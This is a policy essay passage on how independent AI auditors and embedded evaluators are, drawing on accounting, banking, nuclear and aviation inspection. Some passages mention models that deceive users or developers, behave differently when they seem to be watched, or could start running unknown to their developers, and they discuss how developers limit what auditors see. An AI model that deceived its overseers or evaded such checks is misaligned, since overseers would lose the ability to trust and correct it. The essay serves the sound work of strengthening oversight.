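Studies of accountants have produced conflicting results. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China made companies correct their draft accounts more often in a new partner's first year and in a departing partner's last. The second effect suggests that partners work harder when they know a successor will soon read their files. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese listed companies and also found better audits in the three years after a change of partner. But the improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms, and there was none where a handful of large firms dominated. AI auditing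 currently has weak legal institutions and very few firms, so it is hard to tell from this finding whether rotation would improve it.

American evidence gives less support to rotation. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential data on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. It found that audits did not get worse as a partner approached the five-year limit, and it found little sign that they improved when a new partner arrived. Companies did announce more corrections to their published accounts in the two years after a change, which may mean that new partners were finding old mistakes, but the other measures of quality stayed flat. The paper suggests that five years may be too short for standards to slip, or that investors, lawsuits and official inspections keep American auditors careful anyway. AI auditors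 do not yet face much of that pressure.

New auditors can also miss things. *Have You Kept Your Auditor Too Long*, from the University of Kentucky, describes a study of 265 audits that an international firm had graded internally. First-year audits were more likely to get low grades. Grades for privately held clients improved quickly but fell back when the relationship became very long, while grades for public companies kept rising slowly. Gipper and colleagues found that official inspectors were more likely to report faults in the first year after a company changed its audit firm. Carcello and Nagy studied companies cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001. They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and no more likely when the relationship was long.

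Singer and Zhang reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found that false figures lasted a little less than a year on average when the auditor had audited the company for three years or less, and about a year and a half when the auditor had done so for 11 years or more (reported in CPA Practice Advisor, 2018).

The disagreement may arise partly because companies that keep an auditor for decades differ from those that change often. A company with something to hide may go through several auditors, and the new ones will then look bad through no fault of their own. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* found that the differences between long and short relationships exist from the start, and that quality did not change over time when the auditor and client stayed the same. The accounting evidence therefore makes it hard to justify copying rules that require a change of the whole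 firm, and the losses in the first year are a reason to be wary of such rules.

The case for changing individuals is somewhat better, and firms have found ways to make it less disruptive. Gipper and colleagues report in the published version of their study that the incoming partner often "shadows" the outgoing one before a change. CUHK Business School describes research on Chinese audit firms that found no evidence of worse audits when the two partners were closely connected, despite the risk that the successor would inherit the predecessor's loyalties.

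Short absences are riskier. China let audit partners return to a former client after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* finds that those who returned tended to treat the client more favourably. A partner who expects to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the client.

How many auditors a rotation rule requires is simple arithmetic. If each auditor serves for *T* years and must then stay away for *C* years, a client needs at least

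1 + *C* / *T*

auditors, rounded up. The American rule for partners (five years on, five off) needs two people. A developer that changed its auditor every year and kept each one away for four years would need five. In AI the number applies separately to each speciality, so five groups that can test for biological risks would be no help if only one could inspect computer security. Longer terms make rotation much cheaper, though five years is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

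### How closely AI developers and evaluators are connected

Many of the people who now evaluate AI developers used to work for one. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Miles Brundage, who now runs AVERI, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit where METR began as a project. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute.

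Funders belong to the same circle. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, advised the foundation and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and the foundation became one of the largest funders of AI safety work, including evaluations.

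None of this shows that anyone has softened a report, and the foundation deserves credit for disclosing it. Former employees can be the best auditors, because they know where a company would keep unfavorable test results. Some left because they disagreed with their employer, so an outsider might worry that they are biased against it. But a rule like the Qing one would disqualify a large part of this field today and leave few experienced people to do the audits.

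Job moves in the other direction, from tester to developer, may be more of a problem for independence. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it now, whereas someone who has left one has already been paid. Developers can also usually pay far more than a non-profit. Even a tester who hasn't applied for a job has this incentive if they know that the head of the developer's safety team, who will read the report, also does the hiring.

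Shares are the third kind of tie. Developers pay many of their employees partly in shares, so people who leave to become evaluators may still have a large shareholding in their old company. *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, restricts accountants' financial, employment and business relationships with clients. No equivalent rule binds all AI auditors.

### What each remedy costs

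Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Where one organisation lacks the expertise, they suggest using subcontractors or a consortium. These proposals are sensible, but how many auditors remain eligible depends on the details.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it bars nobody from auditing. It works best when it is specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "Some staff have previously worked in industry", but they have reason to get a second opinion if they read that "the person who graded the safeguards helped to build them". Disclosure does not remove the tie, though, and a hospital that reads about it may have no other audit to use.

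**Recusal** means that the person with the tie stays out of the affected part of the work. It suits narrow ties, such as when a tester's former team built one of the filters being tested. A large firm can have a colleague take over, but if a small firm recuses its only biologist, there may be nobody competent to test the biological safeguards, which would be worse than having a biologist with a known bias test them.

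**Divestment**, or selling the shares, achieves more when the holding is large. Suppose a critical report would lower a developer's share price by 2%. A tester who owns $500,000 of its shares would lose $10,000. A tester with $200,000 in an index fund that holds 4% of its assets in the same company would lose $160. A ban on owning any shares would apply to both testers, and would include almost everyone with a pension, because Google, Nvidia and Meta are in most index funds. A limit on direct holdings makes more sense. It should also cover shares in rivals, since someone who owns part of one developer could profit from a harsh report on another.

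Selling shares can also be difficult because a private company often has to approve the sale. In that case, the auditor would need the developer's permission to become independent of it. If a sale is impossible, the auditor could promise any future gain to a charity that has no stake in AI, but that may mean giving up most of their savings, and some good people will stay out of auditing instead.

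**Waiting periods** can be abused if the penalty falls on the audit firm. The SEC bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if certain of the company's managers were on the firm's audit team within the past year. In AI, where there are few evaluators, a developer could use such a rule to get rid of one it disliked by hiring a member of its team. Restricting the person who moves and the developer that hires them would be safer. A private contract may not be enough, because California, where most of the large developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a new job. The state could write an exception into its rules for registered auditors.

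A temporary ban on people who leave a developer to become auditors could cover only their former employer or every developer. The choice can greatly affect how many auditors are available. Suppose 40 people in the world can properly test safeguards against biological weapons, and 25 of them left a developer within the past two years, five from each of five companies. A two-year ban on auditing a former employer would leave 35 people to audit each company, while a two-year ban on auditing any developer would leave 15. The narrower ban deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, and disclosure can cover the rest, such as a grudge against a former competitor.

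**Rotation** takes time because newcomers have to learn how the developer works. Rotating individuals within an auditing organisation, a few at a time, takes less time than changing the organisation. A developer that already uses two evaluators could also have them swap subjects every couple of years, so each regularly sees what the other approved.

### Mapping an audit team's ties

These remedies are much easier to apply before the work starts than after a tester has found something. An audit organisation can begin by asking each team member about the past five years: which developers they worked for or applied to, what shares they and their household own, who pays their salary, and which of the developer's staff they know well. It should also ask who recommended them for the team. *State Control of Bureaucrats under the Qin* (Yates, 1995) describes how officials in the ancient state of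 Qin had guarantors, so the state had a record of who had vouched for whom.

The next step is to compare each tie with the task the person will do. In this invented example, a five-person team from a non-profit is about to audit a developer.

| Member and task | Ties | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, leads the audit | Has led the last two audits of this developer; friendly with its head of safety | She leads this one, with her successor alongside, and then moves to another client |
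| Omar, tests biological safeguards | Left the developer 14 months ago; helped build its pathogen filter; owns $300,000 of its shares | He explains the filter to the team but does not test or grade it; a biologist from another evaluator does |
| Priya, inspects computer security | Her husband works for a rival developer and owns its shares | She stays; a second person checks her most serious findings, and the report discloses the tie |
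| Jonas, interviews staff | Is applying for a job at the developer | He leaves the team |
| Ruth, reviews the draft report | None with the developer; she supervised Lena's doctorate and recommended her for the job | An outside reviewer replaces her |

A form that covered only ties to the developer would have cleared Ruth. Her job is to tell Lena when the report is wrong, and she may be reluctant to do that because she has helped Lena's career. Some evidence suggests that such ties matter. Deng, Zhang and Liu, in *Auditors’ hometown ties and audit quality*, studied Chinese audits from 2007 to 2019 and found lower quality when the auditor in charge and the reviewing auditor came from the same place. The earlier finding about successors was more reassuring, perhaps because a successor takes over later and does not have to contradict a friend during the work.

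The map should also include the organisation. If one foundation pays all five salaries and also owns shares in the developer, perhaps none of the five would think to mention it, because it is not about them personally. Someone other than Lena should draw up the map, since she would otherwise be judging her own friendships.

The developer can check the answers against its own records, because its recruiters know who has applied for a job and its finance department knows who owns shares. Jonas might not mention his application, but the company would have it on file. The developer should send this information to whoever is drawing up the map, but it should not get a veto, because it could then use a trivial tie to remove a tester it found too thorough.

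For this exercise, the non-profit needs one interviewer, one reviewer, a borrowed biologist and perhaps two weeks. If it cannot find the biologist, it has to either let Omar grade his own filter or leave the filter out of the audit. Leaving it out is better, provided the report clearly states that nobody independent tested it. The non-profit can publish a short version of the map with the report, without names or details of marriages.

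It should also update the map during the audit. If the developer's head of safety asks Priya in the sixth week whether she has ever thought of working there, Priya should report the conversation that day, even if she said no.

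## Access to evidence and evaluators who work inside the developer

Even an audit team with no shares in a developer and no friends there depends on the developer's staff for evidence, much as a Ming constable might have relied on thieves for information. The developer decides whether auditors may talk to its staff, read its logs or test a model before release, and it can usually withdraw that access later.

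### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

Anyone can open an account and test how a public product's model and filters respond to ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information. Outsiders limited to these sources can't learn how the company ran its own tests or whether it left out bad results.

The next step is to test a model before its release, which OpenAI has let outsiders do with early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it also saw the model's full reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, this allowed a more confident judgement than usual. But METR assessed only whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, not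 misuse, persuasion or whether the model shared its developer's aims.

Testing shortly before a release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's staff may use a model for months before its public release, and that a badly behaved model could do harm inside the company in that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model. Apollo, an evaluator that specialises in models that deceive their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain work from deeper access, but its argument about timing is sound. To find out when a model began to cheat, an auditor needs checkpoints,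 the copies that a developer saves during training.

Internal records let an auditor compare a company's public statements with its private assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

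That difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's evaluators had the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data. An auditor with only the public version would have had little basis for disagreeing.

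Interviews can reveal things that no one wrote down, and they help an auditor work out which records to ask for. They are also the easiest kind of evidence for a developer to influence, because it can choose which employees are available.

| Access | What it can establish | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released model and its filters treat users | The company's own tests; the model without its filters |
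| Unreleased model, with its reasoning | Dangerous abilities before the public has them | How staff already use it; how it came to behave as it does |
| Checkpoints and training data | When a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it | What managers did when they found out |
| Internal records | Whether the company's evidence supports its public claims | Anything that staff did not record or hand over |
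| Staff interviews and daily presence | Whether people follow the written procedures | What staff don't know or won't say |

Access to many conversations is less useful if the developer chooses them. Suppose a model tries to deceive its users in one conversation out of every 1,000. An auditor who draws 3,000 conversations at random has a 95% chance of including at least one attempt (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the developer picks the 3,000, that calculation no longer holds, and the auditor could read them all without learning how often the model tries to deceive users. An auditor is therefore better off searching the full set than receiving a large sample chosen by the developer.

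The auditor's own account can also affect the results. Transluce, one of the evaluators behind the September open letter, reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. As Krywko describes the study, the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI labs. An evaluator who uses a developer's laptop and internal account may therefore get slightly more cautious answers than a teenager at home would. Even an auditor with full internal access should run some tests from an ordinary account.

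Developers have good reasons to limit access, since others could profit from stealing their model weights or copying their training methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too secret to share, though an auditor would then have to check whether the summary was fair.

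### How access becomes leverage

A developer can weaken an audit without refusing it, by controlling when the auditor arrives and how much the auditor sees. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, wrote that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible advice about testing, but it leaves both decisions to the developer.

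The simplest limit is time. In its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 model, METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that a longer effort would probably have brought out stronger performance. When the launch date is fixed, evaluators who start late can run fewer tests. A developer can cause such a delay without meaning to, because its engineers are busiest just before a launch.

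Confidentiality can weaken the checks inside an audit organisation. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a code name. This is a careful way to keep a promise to a developer, but it also hides the work from most of the people who could spot a colleague's mistake or notice that the colleague had become too sympathetic to the developer.

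An evaluator may also depend on a developer's goodwill for work other than audits. Several developers give METR access and tokens (free use of models), which it uses for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR has described how this dependence affected its work. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. All four companies gave it their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to shut down.

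To get this far, METR let each company leave without public notice at any time until it approved the use of its private information. Readers would therefore never have known if a company had left because it disliked how the assessment was going. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships.

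This is stronger evidence than the general worry that evaluators might feel pressure, because an evaluator lists the concessions it made. The concessions look fairly modest, since a weak and irrelevant claim should perhaps be left out anyway, METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But the list covers only the choices METR noticed, so an evaluator that had gradually become more lenient might have nothing to list.

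The silent exit is the most serious of these concessions because it distorts the whole set of results. If ten developers join an assessment and the three with the worst findings leave, the public reads seven fairly good reports and concludes that the industry is in fairly good shape. Requiring the evaluator to name every company that joins, and every company that leaves early, would prevent this with almost no effort. Some companies might then refuse to join, but the public could at least see that they were absent.

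### The embedding programmes of autumn 2026

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down and said that outsiders working inside the companies could verify that they had done so. Anthropic would give these embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access the same day.

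The first partner Anthropic announced was a commercial one, Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It is good that Anthropic admits this, but Accenture will still have a reason to please a very large customer.

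By contrast, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. In October, during this work, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

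In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A figure like that depends on knowing how the company's researchers work, which no one could have learned by testing a public chatbot. But according to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

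For another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report as evidence, because they had agreed to the work before the new terms. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Within the same few weeks, METR published two reviews of the same company's risk report, using very different amounts of evidence. Someone who knew only that "METR reviewed the report" could not tell which kind of review it was.

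OpenAI's programme followed in November, with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly undermine their developer's control. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

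The fourth organisation, Transluce, is due to start this month. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one used only internally. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce takes no fee and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

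| Evaluator | Developer | Length and size | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks; later, six people with employee-like access | Research speed and risk | No payment; free tokens |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Five-year investment | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly undermine control | Access limited to agreed areas |
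| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | One large training run; monitoring | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No payment; OpenAI approves staff and requests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The inner workings of models | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's work is useful but hard to call an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer.

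Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from junior staff who have misunderstood a project. But it also means that evaluators can use an engineer's account to decide where to look, like a tip from an informant, but can't cite it as evidence. If the engineer's memory is the only proof, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish the claim.

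NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. On the announced terms they are right, because six weeks with a handful of models is less access than a senior employee gets. Mowshowitz agrees, but is also glad that OpenAI has let in credible outsiders when no law required it to. Whether the programme is a first step or a retreat will be clearer in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with deeper access.

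The plan for a second assessment could also affect the first. OpenAI has not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while waiting to hear how much it may see next time. It would be safer to agree on the terms of the second assessment before the first one starts.

### Whether Anthropic's approach amounts to oversight

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Evaluators with access to the inside of a company can observe a great deal, but oversight also requires the power to insist on answers and to stay when the company wants them to leave.

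SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke (Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

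Six people would be between 12% and 29% of METR's 21 to 50 staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Six people can't cover every role at a large developer, but they could still examine one subject well, as METR did with the speed of research.

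Gyges also suggests that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which goes too far. A company that wanted only a friendly endorsement would have been unwise to invite METR, which soon published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But the objection about authority is correct. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there, while the bank supervisors Amodei named as a precedent do not need an invitation.

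### Resident inspectors in other industries

American regulators have kept examiners inside the largest banks for many years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report found that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One employee reported seeing colleagues become captured within weeks of moving into a bank. Beim also put much of the blame on the Fed's own offices, where staff feared contradicting their superiors and waited for everyone to agree before acting.

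In 2013, another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked supervisors from other countries to review its work. It later decided to rotate its examiners more formally and to base more of them in its own offices. They could still go into the banks and demand records. Similarly, an AI evaluator could keep its access to a developer's systems but have its staff write up their findings outside the developer's offices.

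The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed. The supervisors' closeness to the bank was therefore not the main problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI, that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little effect on developers' decisions.

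Inspectors have the strongest rights in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors at American power plants since 1978, and it expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Federal regulations require a plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant and sends supervisors to check that residents remain objective.

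These rules did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. An NRC task force found that the agency and the plant's owner had both failed to follow up on signs of the problem, and inspectors had known about some of the acid deposits. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspection but let the plant keep operating into February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it made that decision largely to spare the owner the cost.

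The officials who made the decision worked at headquarters, not at the plant. An organisation can therefore move its inspectors every few years and still be too lenient if its senior staff worry about the company's finances. The equivalent at an AI evaluator would be a director who softens a report from a team that had stayed independent.

In aviation, inspectors are even closer to the company because they work for it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own engineers to check designs on its behalf. Boeing's engineers did much of this work for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee investigated and published its findings in 2020, citing a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the engineers who responded to the survey, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about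 the consequences of reporting it.

Congress then required the FAA to approve each of these engineers individually and assign them FAA advisers, and it prohibited companies from interfering with the engineers' work. Boeing also changed who managed them. In 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that this restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them, because managers could still affect an engineer's pay and chances of being laid off.

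That is the clearest official finding that a particular measure helped, and it concerned who managed the inspectors rather than how much they could see. The reviews of banking and nuclear power recommended rotation, more supervision and a greater willingness to challenge companies, but did not measure how much each would help. None of these cases suggests that inspectors should stay outside the companies they inspect. The NRC kept its resident inspectors at the plants after Davis-Besse, and bank examiners who moved back to their own offices kept their right to see the banks' books.

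| Inspectors | Who employs them | What gives them access | If the company shuts them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | The regulator | Law | The bank faces penalties |
| Nuclear residents | The regulator | Federal regulations | The plant breaks the terms on which it operates |
| Boeing's engineers acting for the FAA | Boeing | Delegation by the FAA | The FAA can take the work back |
| Embedded AI evaluators | An outside organisation | A contract with the developer | The developer gets bad publicity |

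AI evaluators have one advantage over Boeing's engineers, which is that the developer doesn't set their salaries. Otherwise, their position is the weakest in the table. They could become as friendly with the developer's staff as bank examiners can with a bank's, but they lack the power that makes up for this in an examiner's case.

### Whether embedding is worth the risk

The main benefit of embedding evaluators is better evidence. Outsiders could not have calculated the 1.97 figure from Anthropic's public report, and they can't search the records of a training run they don't know about. This benefit is likely to grow as developers use their strongest models internally, sometimes long before release, because auditors will learn less about a developer's most capable system by testing its public product.

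Embedding could also give faster warning. An embedded evaluator can ask about a monitoring alert the day after seeing it, while an annual audit might find it months later or not at all. This benefit is mostly a prediction, because the programmes are only weeks or months old. It also depends on the evaluator being able to tell someone outside the team at once. An evaluator who has to wait for a final report, and then for the developer's comments on it, could know about a serious danger for months without being able to warn anyone.

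Evaluators who work inside a developer may come to sympathize with it or depend on it, and their presence may make it look safer than it is. There are many accounts of such sympathy, from Chiodo's Friday drinks to the New York Fed, but little measurement of it. The study of factory inspections found that familiarity had only a modest effect, but those inspectors made short visits, so sharing an office for months could well have a larger one. Even so, an evaluator who sees ten times as much evidence and reports it a little too kindly may tell the public more than a strict evaluator who sees almost nothing.

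That trade is much worse if the developer also controls the evidence. A sympathetic evaluator with free access will come across some bad news by accident, but one who depends on the developer for every file will see less of it and will also judge it more kindly. Dependence therefore deserves more attention than sympathy, and a contract can reduce it. The developer could commit to a fixed period of access that it can end early only for a specific breach of security. Transluce has already secured the right to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions, and other evaluators should ask for the same.

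**Reputational cover** is harder to deal with. A company can announce that it has let evaluators in on the day they arrive, and many people will remember the announcement better than a careful report six months later. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change what employers did. Anthropic rightly insists that evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for its models, but a customer who hears that METR works inside the company may still assume that METR has approved the product.

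A developer could limit this by describing the evaluator's job whenever it mentions the evaluator. "METR examined how much AI speeds up our research" is accurate, while "independent experts are embedded in our company" could lead people to imagine a much wider inspection. An evaluator could require this wording in its contract and publicly correct the developer if it didn't comply.

The best way to keep most of the benefit of having evaluators inside the developer is probably to separate the people who gather evidence from the people who decide what it means. In a team of six, four might work at the developer, where they would collect logs, run tests and talk to engineers. The other two would work elsewhere and have no social or working contact with the developer's staff, but they would read the same evidence and decide how serious each finding was. If the four thought a failed safeguard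 was minor and the two disagreed, the report would give both views.

This arrangement has drawbacks. The two outsiders will sometimes misread a log that an engineer could have quickly explained, and a small evaluator may not have two qualified people to spare. The developer would also have to let them see secret material away from its offices, or in a secure room in a building where its staff do not work. Anthropic and OpenAI have already paid for desks, laptops and computing power, so a separate room seems a reasonable request.

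## Who controls the report

A report that gives two views of a failed safeguard is useful only if somebody outside the developer can read it. An honest evaluator's work won't make customers safer if the developer keeps the faulty part of the system out of the audit, delays the report until nobody needs it, or reduces a serious fault to one vague sentence. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

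### How a finding reaches the public

In the spring of 2026, METR found a mistake in how Anthropic had reported a staff survey. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence, in its February risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote that none of them believed it met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of them had at first given a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five, and counted one of them as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

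**Scope** is set before the auditor finds anything. METR reviewed only the section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons, and it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold some of the evidence behind its argument. Leaving out the weapons sections was sensible, since METR says it lacks expertise in those weapons. But a developer that expected trouble in one area could leave it out of the contract, and then there would be no finding to suppress. Developers also have security reasons for limiting scope. After incidents involving outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers and how it handles their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

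**The check for secrets** gives a developer its most direct control over the report. METR learned about the missing answer in private correspondence, and its confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR could have told readers if it had. But Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. A veto was less attractive because METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people might have asked what had happened to it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

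OpenAI's usual terms are broader, judging by the sample clauses in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A tester must get written approval before publishing anything, and whatever the tester produces with an unreleased version of a model is confidential. Tests with the safeguards removed best reveal what a model could do if misused, but OpenAI can keep their results private longest because it may never release that version. Another clause ends most confidentiality after two years, but by then the model will probably be obsolete. The terms of the contract are confidential too, so a tester may need permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the clauses.

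When a developer corrects its report in response to a review, the reviewer's finding can disappear without anyone censoring it. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It then expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, which would make the criticism out of date. METR therefore wrote two reviews, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. It published both and recommended the first (METR, 2026). If an evaluator publishes only the second kind, readers never learn that the company's original account was wrong.

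Most readers will read only the summary. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. For example, the lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "<50% chance", so those who thought the chance was 1% and those who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. A developer could write in its release document that "METR agrees the risk is very low", which would be true but would leave out nearly everything METR found.

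An evaluator's report can be published in full on quite different terms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed four sets of terms in a survey of AI companies. Evaluators could publish without the company's approval once the model was released, or publish after the company had reviewed the report. The company could promise to reproduce an independent report without redactions, or it could review the report and publish it itself. Under the last arrangement, the evaluator has little control over when the report appears.

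METR's review took nine weeks from its official start to publication. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's own work took up much of those nine weeks, but a developer that took two months to approve a finished report could make it equally out of date without refusing permission.

### Censors and sealed letters

A Chinese official who wanted to report his superior had a similar problem, because his complaint would normally pass through the superior's office. Censors could avoid this. The Ming dynasty had about 110 investigating censors. They held only the seventh of nine ranks, but each could send a memorial (a written report to the throne) without his chief's consent and accuse ministers far above him.

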